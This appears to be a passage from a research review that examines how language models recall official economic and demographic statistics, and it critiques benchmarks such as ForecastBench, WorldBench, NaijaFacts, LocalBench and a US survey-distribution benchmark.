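| Forecasts | GPT-4 Turbo's error | Cleveland Fed's error | Ratio | GPT-4 Turbo wrong on direction | Cleveland Fed wrong on direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
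| Simulated, January 2019 to April 2023 | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Simulated, May 2023 to April 2024 | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Real time, May 2024 to June 2025 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's real-time forecasts were the most accurate of the three sets, with a typical error of about 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.47 in the first set. Inflation was more stable by then and much easier to predict. The forecasts got worse only relative to the Cleveland Fed's, whose errors shrank far more. GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts for the following twelve months also hardly changed from month to month, whatever the latest inflation figure was.

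In the middle row, all the simulated questions were sent within two days of each other, and accuracy fell sharply for dates after April 2023, the knowledge cutoff OpenAI originally gave for the model. OpenAI's later documentation gives December 2023. A researcher who trusted the later date would have assumed that the model's training data covered the eight months in which its forecasts were poor.

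One of the simulated forecasts shows how memorised data can affect the answers. For dates in May 2021, Alam and colleagues asked for forecasts of US inflation a year ahead. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, yet 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%, close to the actual May 2022 figure of 8.53%.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so its forecasts are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round of a forecasting tournament, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The warning about simulated forecasts still applies to new models, and it matters more for models with better memory.

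### Published figures that models have not learned

These tests don't show that models have memorised everything a government publishes, because the series they use are among the most quoted numbers in the world. A model may never have learned a figure that is in a downloadable file.

Majithia and Simperl (2024), of the Open Data Institute in London, tested this for data.gov.uk, the British government's open data site, in *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*. They chose five datasets, on smoke alarms in homes, police stop and search, injuries to rail workers, deaths from air pollution in London and the prices farmers pay. They asked three small models one question about each: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Each question had thirteen versions. Twelve were unfinished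 sentences or table rows for the model to complete, some with earlier values of the series as examples, and one was a direct question to the chat version. The models produced the official figure in five of the 195 trials.

Majithia and Simperl's test is too weak to support their conclusion that data.gov.uk "is not a data provider for AI". They also asked the models for two widely reported numbers from other sources, the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK population, and only Llama got any of those right. Qwen and Gemma failed on figures that must have appeared often in their training data, so their failure on stop and search rates is not evidence about data.gov.uk. Only Llama's 65 trials are informative. The five successes are doubtful evidence, since a model that has just read five earlier values of a slow-moving series can sometimes guess the next.

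Their other experiment gave a different result for government web pages. They used unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen text, to remove about 20 pages on welfare benefits. The models then made an average of 42.6% more factual errors on questions about benefits. The effect was largest for topics that few other websites covered, such as how two benefits interact.

How often a subject appears in the training data and how large the model is both affect recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics, from broad fields to subjects with fewer than 50 publications, and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models they fitted this formula:

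quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the data. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 within the Llama family, and ten times as many works on the topic raised it by about 0.08 across families.

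Smith and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model stores more facts than it has room to keep separate, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact, and larger models have less interference. They offer this explanation to motivate the formula, not to prove it, and they tested references, not statistics. If the pattern carries over to statistics, the models in the data.gov.uk test were close to the worst choice, because they were tiny and were tested on obscure figures. Models would also be expected to have weak recall for countries whose statistics few people write about, including many in Africa.

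A model may also hold information that doesn't appear in its answers. In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England staff working paper, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) studied hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and took the 4,096 numbers that one of its layers produced at the last word. They fitted a linear regression to estimate the missing statistic from those numbers, using counties in some US states, and tested it on counties in other states. They did the same for districts in Britain and Germany and regions across the European Union.

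For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the model's written answers were at least as good as the regression, and the model gave the exact population of many large counties. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the regression did much better. For most variables other than population, the written answers clustered on a few values, as if the model were picking a plausible round number.

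Success was measured by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the counties and can be high even when every number is off. The regression did not reproduce exact values, so it would fail a benchmark that allowed an error of 1%. The hidden states seem to contain rough information about each county, not a copy of the table. Still, a wrong written answer about a county's mortgages is weak evidence that the training data contained nothing about the county's economy.

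### Limits of detection

A long run of exact answers to direct questions shows that a model has learned a series, because it could not have guessed 108 monthly job figures. Wrong answers don't show that it hasn't learned the series, since different prompts might still produce the figures.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o's memory of Apple's share price. The model's average error fell from 36% to 6% when the prompt included the previous two months' prices, which they took as a sign that asking without those prices had understated its memory. But the same hint also cut the error from 15% to 4% after the training cutoff, when the model had no prices to remember, because recent prices are enough to guess the next one fairly well. A tester who supplies recent values therefore needs a control period, or at least a comparison with the rule that nothing changes.

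Comparing scores before and after the cutoff works better, provided the cutoff date is right and there are enough later figures. Official series grow slowly. With six quarters of GDP, a forecaster who is right 70% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all six right, which would look the same as having memorised the figures. So good results on decades of old data, plus similar results on a handful of figures from after the cutoff, do not rule out memorisation. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend making the later data the main test, or using models trained only on text up to a chosen date.

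### Questions about figures that nobody has published yet

Another way to keep answers out of the training data is to ask questions that can't be answered yet. ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced and the Forecasting Research Institute runs, takes this approach. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, it issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software writes the other half from templates and live data feeds, including FRED, and checks every night which questions now have answers. One question from September 2025 asked whether the Cleveland Fed's measure of 30-year expected inflation would be higher a year later. The prompt includes the latest value, usually about ten days old. According to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards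 for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), each data question can have up to eight deadlines, from one week to ten years away.

Models answer with a probability, and the basic measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A model that gives a 70% probability to an event that happens scores 0.09, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty because models released at different times face different questions. It now shows them on a scale from 0 to 100%, where higher is better.

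Few of the data questions concern the kind of figures that statistical offices produce. According to the templates listed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), every question from DBnomics, a database that collects series from many official providers, was about the temperature at a French weather station. The FRED questions ask whether a series will have risen by a certain date. The 40 that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) examined used 36 series, including interest rates, exchange rates, share indices and banking data. About half of these series moved like a random walk, whose direction no forecaster can predict much better than a coin toss. Market series suit an automated benchmark because new values arrive daily and agencies seldom revise them. Questions about GDP or payrolls would bring back all the problems of vintages.

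AI systems do well on these questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that 17 systems ranked above superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on an early leaderboard for data questions. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. It also noted that data questions may favour AI, because much of the work is looking up past values. It planned new data questions for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for a range of values. At least one other benchmark, FutureX, already asks for the number itself, such as the interest rate New Zealand's central bank would announce on 2 September 2026.

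A question written before a figure is published can test forecasting, search or recall, depending on when it is asked and which model answers it. For example, the final revision to the March 2026 job count is due in February 2027. In December 2026, a model has to forecast the figure. This is an unusual forecast, because the month is long past and employers have already filed the records that will settle the answer. The day after publication, a model with web search can look the number up, while one without search still has to guess. Later models, with training data that run past February 2027, may recall it.

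Old forecasting questions become recall questions for any model trained after the answers appeared. For example, a model built in 2024 cannot be fairly tested on events of 2023 (*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, 2025). Anyone who reuses ForecastBench's archive also has to remove duplicates, because the same question can appear in several rounds with a different forecast date or deadline (*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026).

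Questions about unpublished figures can't be scored until the figures come out, and ForecastBench ranks a new system on its main leaderboard only after the system has built up 50 days of predictions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tries to avoid this delay by replaying past events, using 287 questions drawn partly from recurring data releases. One of the three main errors it found was that AI agents preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements. Replays are quick and repeatable, but each question is a fair test of forecasting only for models whose training data ended before the answer was published. A benchmark that stores the publication date of every answer can automatically drop the unfair questions for each model, as long as the developer has given the correct training cutoff.

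## NaijaFacts: national statistics from Nigeria and the rest of Africa

Most of the figures in the tests so far are American or British, and models may know much less about other countries. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) checked this by asking the same questions about almost every country. Its 2,225 questions cover 11 World Bank indicators, such as population, unemployment, maternal mortality and carbon dioxide emissions per head. The 20 models tested were released in 2023 and included GPT-4, Gemini and several versions of Llama 2.

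The prompt contained one worked example, for Switzerland, and told the model to reply with a number only. Software extracted the number and compared it with the World Bank's. For a model's answer a and a gold answer b, the error was:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

An exact answer scores 0, and an answer of half or double the true value scores 0.5. The researchers left out questions where the software found no usable number, so abstentions don't count as errors.

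The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. It rose as national income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. All 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions, nearly always far larger than the gap between random groups of countries.

Part of the gap may come more from how easy some figures are to guess than from what models know. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can get Norway's figure right without having learned anything about Norway, while a poor country's figure is much harder to guess. Emissions per head, which were among the indicators with the largest gaps, can be so low that a small difference counts as a large error. If the true value is 0.1 tonnes, a guess of 0.2 tonnes counts as an error of 0.5.

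The questions gave no year, and each gold answer was an average of the World Bank's figures for the previous three years. Averaging let the researchers include countries with missing data, but the result usually matches no published figure. This matters little when typical errors are 30% or 40%, and Moayeri and colleagues found similar gaps between countries when they specified a year. But these averages would be unsuitable for a test with a 1% tolerance, because the latest population of a country growing by 3% a year is already about 3% above its three-year average.

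Other researchers have found similar gaps outside statistics. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that models check statements from the Global North more accurately than statements from the Global South. In *ListQA* (2026), a test built on Wikipedia content, models scored worst on Africa and Asia. These low scores hardly affected their overall scores, because North American content made up 78% of the questions.

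### A grid of countries and languages

Moayeri and colleagues asked all their questions in English, but many Nigerians would ask in another language. If a model answers a question in Yorùbá incorrectly, it may never have learned the figure, or it may have learned it from English text and be unable to connect it with the question. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that distinguishes these two causes, built by researchers at Amazon Web Services and Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria.

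Native speakers at the university wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin about population and health statistics, then translated them into English. The researchers also made British and American versions of every question in all five languages. Each model had to answer 1,500 items across the three countries and five languages.

If a model gives the right British fertility rate in both English and Yorùbá but the wrong Nigerian rate in both, it can evidently process the question in Yorùbá, so it must lack the Nigerian figure. If it gives the right Nigerian rate in English but a wrong one in Yorùbá, it has the figure and the language is the obstacle. Over many questions, the accuracy gap between countries in one language measures missing knowledge, and the gap between languages for one country measures how much accuracy the model loses because of the language.

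The Nigerian answers come from the country's National Population Commission, its National Bureau of Statistics and, above all, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. It is part of the DHS Program, a series of household surveys in more than 90 countries that has since lost its American funding. Interviewers questioned 39,050 women between December 2023 and May 2024, according to the DHS Program's *2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey*. The total fertility rate in the survey was 4.8 children per woman, down from 5.3 in 2018, according to *Nigeria's total fertility rate drops to 4.8 per woman in five years* in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard.

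An AI research assistant searched official sources for the British and American answers, and the four native speakers who wrote the questions checked and corrected what it found.

### Scores for Nigeria, Britain and the United States

The table gives the percentage of the 100 Nigerian questions that each model answered correctly. The last two are small open models that their developers adapted to African languages.

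| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLaS | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

No model scored above 31% in any language, although the three strongest scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions in English. With 100 questions, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, so GPT-5.6's higher score in Igbo than in English is weak evidence that it does better in Igbo. The test included no Google model and predates today's leading models.

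Averaging over all eight models gives the grid of countries and languages:

| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Missing knowledge lowers the models' scores more than language does, but by a smaller margin than Afolabi and colleagues conclude. In English, the models score 30 points lower on Nigerian questions than on British or American ones, while switching from English to Yorùbá lowers the Nigerian score by only 9 points. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a model that starts at 20% can lose at most 20 points. On the British and American questions, where the average starts near 50%, switching to Yorùbá lowers scores by 22 to 24 points. In proportion,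 the models lose 44% to 47% of their correct answers in Yorùbá whichever country the question is about, and about 60% when an English question is about Nigeria instead of Britain or the United States.

The average also hides a split between models. On British and American questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, with differences between −6 and +3 points, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two-thirds of their accuracy. Language is therefore a small obstacle for the strongest models, and their low scores on Nigerian questions must have another cause.

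To find out whether models knew the answers but couldn't express them, the researchers asked the Nigerian questions again in the four Nigerian languages and requested answers in English. Average accuracy hardly changed, rising by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Pidgin, and falling by 0.2 for Igbo and 0.9 for Hausa. The researchers infer that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact.

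That claim is too strong. Most of the answers are numbers, which are easy to write in any language, but the questions were still in Yorùbá, so a model could misunderstand them. One question asked for the age range of the women in the 2024 survey, which was 15 to 49. All eight models answered correctly in English but only four did in Yorùbá, so the other four had the fact and failed to produce it.

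Whether models' errors come mainly from missing knowledge or from difficulty with the language also depends on the subject. Afolabi and colleagues contrast their result with Afri-MCQA, a set of 7,500 questions about everyday culture in 15 African languages, whose creators found language to be the main obstacle. Afolabi's team suggests that web text covers everyday culture well, so errors there come mainly from language, whereas models know few Nigerian statistics to begin with.

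### Models adapted to Nigerian languages

One of the two adapted models, N-ATLaS, is a Nigerian government project. The communications minister announced it during the United Nations General Assembly, with support for Yorùbá, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English (TechAfrica News, 2025). N-ATLaS scored 15% on the Nigerian questions in English and only 6% in Igbo, although its developers had trained it on about 200,000 Igbo examples. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to Nigerian languages doesn't teach it Nigerian facts.

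N-ATLaS, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted from Llama 3, averaged 9.2% across the four Nigerian languages. Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, had the same average, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, averaged 6.2%. Adaptation may have helped N-ATLaS a good deal for its size, but NaijaFacts can't settle this because it did not test the unadapted Llama 3 model that N-ATLaS started from.

### One report behind 81 questions

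Of the 100 Nigerian items, 81 come from the final report of the 2024 health survey. Like questions drawn from a single census table, they are not independent of each other. Statisticians estimate how many independent questions such a group is worth with this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation between answering one question correctly and answering another correctly. Nobody has measured ρ for this benchmark, but even a low value of 0.05 would make the 81 questions equivalent to only about 16 independent ones. The margin of nine points is therefore too narrow for any claim about Nigerian statistics in general.

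Three of the eight models also predate the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024* (2025), which appeared in October 2025. AfroLlama-V1 dates from 2024 and N-ATLaS from September 2025, and Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)* dates Qwen3 to July 2025. These models' low scores are partly due to their age, because they could have learned only what was in earlier publications, such as the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023–24 Key Indicators Report* (2024), which gave preliminary results.

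Training data that ended too early does not explain the scores of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 as the end of the model's training data, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a knowledge cutoff of February 2026. Both models could have learned the final report, and both scored 28% in English. Still, the report came out only months before their cutoffs, and the Federal Reserve test found weaker recall for the last year of training data.

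Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did about as poorly on Nigeria's 2006 census (9.2% correct) as on the 2024 survey (8.6%). But only three questions concern the 2006 census. Across eight models and five languages, that makes 120 answers, 11 of them correct, which is too few to show that a figure's age makes no difference. The census is also a poor comparison because political disputes cast doubt on its accuracy, as Africa Check's *What fact-checking in 'Naija' has been like, one year on* (2017) noted.

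Another 11 questions are about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR (total fertility rate) stands for. The models got 59.8% of these right, which accounts for more than 40% of all their correct answers on Nigeria. Without these questions, average accuracy across the five languages drops from about 15% to about 10%.

The British and American questions match the Nigerian ones less closely than the design suggests. Neither country takes part in the DHS Program, so the researchers had to find equivalents for questions written around a Nigerian survey report. The answers came from an AI assistant that searched the web. Using one favours figures that are easy to find online and so more likely to be in training data. Some answers are also easier to guess, because eight British and nine American items use international data on water and sanitation, where rich countries are close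 to 100%. These differences probably widen the 30-point gap, but they seem unlikely to account for most of it.

### A contestant as grader

Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own. Its Nigerian scores in English were level with GPT-5.6's and Grok 4.6's, so there is no sign that it favoured itself much. But no human or second model checked its decisions, a step Afolabi and colleagues leave to future work. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, checked a sample of the SimpleQA grader's decisions by hand.

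The grading prompt sets no numerical tolerance. It accepts numbers that are "the same or very close" and gives two examples: 89% for 88.9%, and 59,597,542 for 59,597,300. These differ by about 0.1% and 0.0004%, which suggests that the grader should allow only for rounding. But the wording is looser, and the grader may mark an answer wrong only if it is "genuinely wrong", empty or a refusal. If the report gives a fertility rate of 4.8 and a model answers 4.7, the grader has to decide whether a 2% difference is very close.

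Lenient grading matters more when most answers are wrong. On the 81 survey questions, 8.6% of answers were marked correct. If the grader passed one wrong answer in fifty, those mistakes would make up about a fifth of the correct marks. A fixed percentage tolerance would remove this doubt and let other researchers reproduce the scores without the same grader.

The benchmark also scores refusals and false figures the same, so the results show how rarely models were right but not how often they gave false figures.

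### The extension to 54 countries

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, Afolabi and colleagues built similar question sets in English for all 54 African countries, with 118 to 125 questions each and 6,689 in total. They kept the mix of subjects the same for every country and added questions on culture and politics.

For these sets, a program fetched the statistical answers from the World Bank's World Development Indicators and the DHS Program's health survey database, which outside software can access. No language model copied the numbers, so the answer key can't contain a figure that a model invented or mistyped. The researchers could also check any answer by fetching it again. When a value was missing or ambiguous, they dropped the question.

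The two databases sometimes disagree, for example on fertility, so the researchers used one source per indicator for all countries. Otherwise, a difference between Kenya and Mali might come from the choice of database. The World Bank's *Fertility rate, total (births per woman)* lists the United Nations' population projections among its sources, along with national statistical offices. Some gold answers may therefore be international estimates, although Afolabi and colleagues describe every answer as coming from the country's own record. The databases could also revise a value after it was fetched, so the stored answer needs a date.

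A fixed source keeps the answer key consistent, but a model can still answer with the correct figure from the other database. The researchers therefore gave the grader notes on each question, listing the variants to accept and the plausible answers to reject.

Claude Opus 5 was the only model tested on these sets, and it also graded the answers. It answered 95.8% of the 689 culture questions and 97.7% of the 642 politics questions correctly, but only 26.0% of the 5,358 questions on statistics. A benchmark limited to questions about capitals, leaders and landmarks would have suggested that the model knew Africa very well.

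Overall scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. These figures understate the differences between countries because each set includes about 25 easy questions on culture and politics. If the model got nearly all of those right everywhere, it answered roughly one in ten of the statistical questions correctly for Chad and about half for Morocco. This gap is wider than the one between Nigeria and Britain in the eight-model average, which is a reason not to treat African statistics as equally difficult across countries.

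### Why the figures are hard to recall

Afolabi and colleagues think the problem is the format of the statistics. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training data consist mostly of ordinary prose, so a model could learn very little from the reports.

The gap between politics and statistics fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that few people write about the figures. The answers for the 54 countries are in online databases as well as PDF reports, but Claude Opus 5 got about three-quarters of them wrong. British and American statistics also start out in tables, but newspapers, textbooks and websites repeat the main ones many times. Smith and colleagues' test of scholarly references also found better recall for subjects with more published work.

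Afolabi and colleagues argue that online prominence is not the cause, because the models did equally well on Britain and the United States even though the United States has a much larger presence online. But both countries may already have so much coverage that more makes no difference, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about Nigeria, which has far less coverage than either.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Developers could convert the tables into sentences and add them to the training data if the format is the problem, but one converted copy of each table might not be enough if the problem is too little repetition. Afolabi and colleagues propose adding statistical tables during training as a next step but have not tried it.

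Figures for American counties help separate the effect of geography from the difficulty of recalling numbers. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 14,782 questions about 526 counties. Some questions came from local news and Reddit discussions. Others asked for official figures, such as median household income, or compared two counties.

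The best score on the non-numerical questions was 56.8%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The best on the numerical questions was 15.5%, for GPT-4.1 with web search. Without search, the best scores were 52.5% and 12.8%, both for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Software graded the numerical replies, accepting numbers within 2% of the gold answer, and a model graded the rest. Gao and colleagues compared the model's grades with human judgements on 200 replies and found 96% agreement. The different grading rules account for some of the gap between the numerical and non-numerical scores, but probably not all of it.

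Search helped less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract's 13.6-point gain for Gemini is the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 4.3 points on non-numerical questions and nothing on numerical ones. GPT-4.1 gained 9.3 points on numerical questions and lost 11.4 on non-numerical ones.

Gao and colleagues attribute the poor numerical results to the design of current models, which they consider badly suited to precise local figures. But they didn't test whether the figures appeared in the training data often enough for the models to learn them, and a rural county's share of long-term residents probably did not. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), a follow-up with more than 12,000 questions, again found weak numerical performance on questions based on census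 data.

The county results show that models can find an American figure as hard to recall as a Nigerian one if few people quote it. They don't explain the whole Nigerian gap, because the comparison with Britain and the United States uses national figures for all three countries. Models probably recall numbers less reliably than other facts, and Nigeria's numbers probably appear less often in their training data.

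Retrieval avoids the problem of recall, whatever causes it. In the 2024 test of World Bank indicators, web search cut a Cohere model's average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and shrank the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. A direct connection to the data can do better. *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, 2026) announced a US government pilot that linked models to federal databases through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reported that ChatGPT and Gemini initially answered 0% of queries correctly on federal spending and 2.1% on local health data, and that accuracy across the two datasets rose to 95% with the connection.

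The health surveys now offer the same kind of connection. The DHS Program's *DHS API* lists instructions for linking its database to Claude and to OpenAI's software. A model with that link could look up many of the answers in the 54-country test at their source, and the test would then measure whether the model picked the right indicator, survey and year.

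## Census and survey data as a test of whether models know population distributions

Most questions in the Nigerian and county benchmarks had a single published figure as the answer, but many of the questions people ask chatbots are about likelihood. A 45-year-old woman who is always tired might ask how likely a woman of her age and weight is to have diabetes. Perhaps no statistical office has published that exact number, but it can be estimated from a large health survey that includes many women like her. To answer from memory, a model must have learned a distribution, meaning the share of people in each group who have a given characteristic.

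*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 169 tasks built on ten US datasets. Each task is a set of related questions. "Diabetes by state", for example, has questions about every state. In 75 tasks, the questions specify one thing about a person, such as age. In the other 94, they specify two to five, such as age, sex and income, and the answer is always yes or no.

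| Dataset | Tasks with one condition | Tasks with two to five |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (health, by telephone) | 9 | 39 |
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health | 10 | 33 |
| Survey of Consumer Finances | 15 | 11 |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey | 10 | 11 |
| American Community Survey (census) | 12 | 0 |
| General Social Survey (political views) | 10 | 0 |
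| National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) | 4 | 0 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers by occupation | 2 | 0 |
| FBI arrest statistics | 2 | 0 |
| Department of Education, degrees by sex | 1 | 0 |

Nine of the ten surveys come from federal agencies. A research organisation at the University of Chicago runs the other, the General Social Survey. The first four surveys supply 138 of the 169 tasks, so an overall average mostly measures how well models know Americans' health, drug use and household finances.

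### Two ways of asking

Plečko and colleagues asked the models each question in two forms. The first is a direct question, such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with "yes" and "no" labelled A and B. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next word or symbol, and researchers can read these probabilities in models whose parameters are public. If the model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B 0.03, its implied share of 16-year-olds who have used marijuana is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Models can favour a particular letter, so the researchers repeated each question with the labels in different orders and averaged the results.

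The second form asks for the probability itself. The model chooses 0%, 100% or one of twenty bands of five percentage points between them. Each band counts as its midpoint, so "10%–15%" counts as 12.5%.

The direct question is a doubtful test of knowledge. If 12% of a group has diabetes, "no" is the best guess about any one member, and a model that always answers "no" will be right 88% of the time. The same model scores zero on the tasks with several conditions, because its answers don't vary in the same proportions as the population. The direct question suits researchers who want a model to stand in for survey respondents. The second form, which asks for the rate, is a better guide to factual accuracy, because someone who wants to know the rate would ask for it.

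### The distance score

The score is calculated from the distance D between the model's distribution and the true one. D is the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute difference between the model's share and the true share. For a yes-or-no question, this is twice the difference in the "yes" share. If the true "yes" share is 12% and the model's answer is 20%, the "yes" and "no" shares each differ by 0.08, so D = 0.16. When a task covers several groups, each group's distance is weighted by the group's size.

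A distance of 0.16 means little alone, so the researchers compared it with D₀, the distance of an uninformed guess:

S = 100 × max(1 − D/D₀, 0)

They used two uninformed guesses. One is a coin flip, which gives every answer the same probability. The other, for yes-or-no outcomes, always gives whichever answer is more common overall. The choice matters a great deal in the diabetes example:

| Uninformed guess | D₀ | Score for answering 20% when the truth is 12% |
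|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.24 | 33 |
| Coin flip | 0.76 | 79 |

The formula uses whichever guess is closer to the truth, which here gives 33. However, the paper adds the constant answer for the tasks with several conditions. If the one-condition tasks leave it out, the same error would score 79 on them and 33 on the harder tasks, so models would seem to do worse on the harder tasks even if they knew just as much.

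The same error also lowers the score more when the outcome is rare. An answer that is 5.5 percentage points too high scores 78 when the truth is 25%, 54 when it is 12% and 0 when it is 2%. With the constant "no" as the comparison, any answer of at least twice the true rate scores zero. A model can therefore score zero for estimating heroin use at 7.5% instead of 2%, even though it correctly identifies heroin use as rare.

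The paper's text and its printed formula also differ on which models score 100. Under the text's rule, a model scores 100 if its distance is no larger than sampling error could produce. To find that limit, the researchers repeatedly drew random records from the survey, recomputed the distribution each time and took the distance that only 5% of the redrawn samples exceeded. Under the formula, a model scores 100 only if its distance is zero. If the sampling limit is 0.02, a model with D = 0.16 scores 36 under the text's rule and 33 under the formula, while a model exactly at the limit scores 100 under the text's rule and 92 under the formula. The difference is small for weak models but would matter for strong ones.

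### Results

These are the best average scores among the open models, such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4:

| Form of question | One condition | Two to five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the probability | 41 | 33 |

Plečko and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but only on 63 of the 94 harder tasks and only by asking for probabilities. OpenAI doesn't release next-word probabilities for these models, and estimating a share by repeating a direct question is expensive. Even 100 repeats would leave a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. Both did better than the open models.

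On the same 63 tasks, giving the true national average for every group would have scored 46, even though that answer contains no information about how the groups differ. For example, if 4% of younger people and 20% of older people have a condition, and the two groups are equally large, the average is 12%. Answering 12% for both groups is wrong by 8 points each time, which scores 33. Plečko and colleagues note that every model would score close to zero if the national average were used as the zero point. This comparison is demanding, since nobody gave the models the true average, but it shows that the models' knowledge of particular groups added little.

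Web search didn't help in the one small trial of it, in which GPT-4.1 again scored zero on all 11 tasks where it had scored zero without web access. The tasks come from only two surveys, with eight on marijuana, two on health insurance and one on cigarettes. The scoring may also have hidden some progress. A coin flip is almost exactly right where about half of a group has used marijuana, and so is always answering "yes" where nearly everyone has insurance, so a model could move much closer to the truth on such tasks and still score zero.

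Models did best on the FBI, American Community Survey, degree and occupation data. Agencies publish the detailed tables for all of these except the American Community Survey on their websites, so the models may have learned them. But the three datasets with published tables supply only five tasks, and only one of those covers degrees.

Plečko and colleagues looked for memorisation by measuring entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A model puts nearly all its probability on an answer it has memorised, so memorised questions should have low entropy and high scores. The paper reports no positive correlation between entropy and score in Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, but memorisation would produce a negative one. The check also tests for the less likely kind of contamination. The benchmark is newer than the models, so its questions were probably not in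 their training data, but the agencies' tables may well have been.

The researchers then tried to teach the distributions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They sampled 2,500 people from the drug survey and 2,500 from the telephone health survey, had a third model write a short story about each person that mentioned their survey answers, and trained the two models on the stories. When they asked for probabilities on the drug tasks, Llama improved on six of the ten one-condition tasks and Mistral on three. Both models scored zero on all 33 harder drug tasks before and after the training. The health results were mixed.

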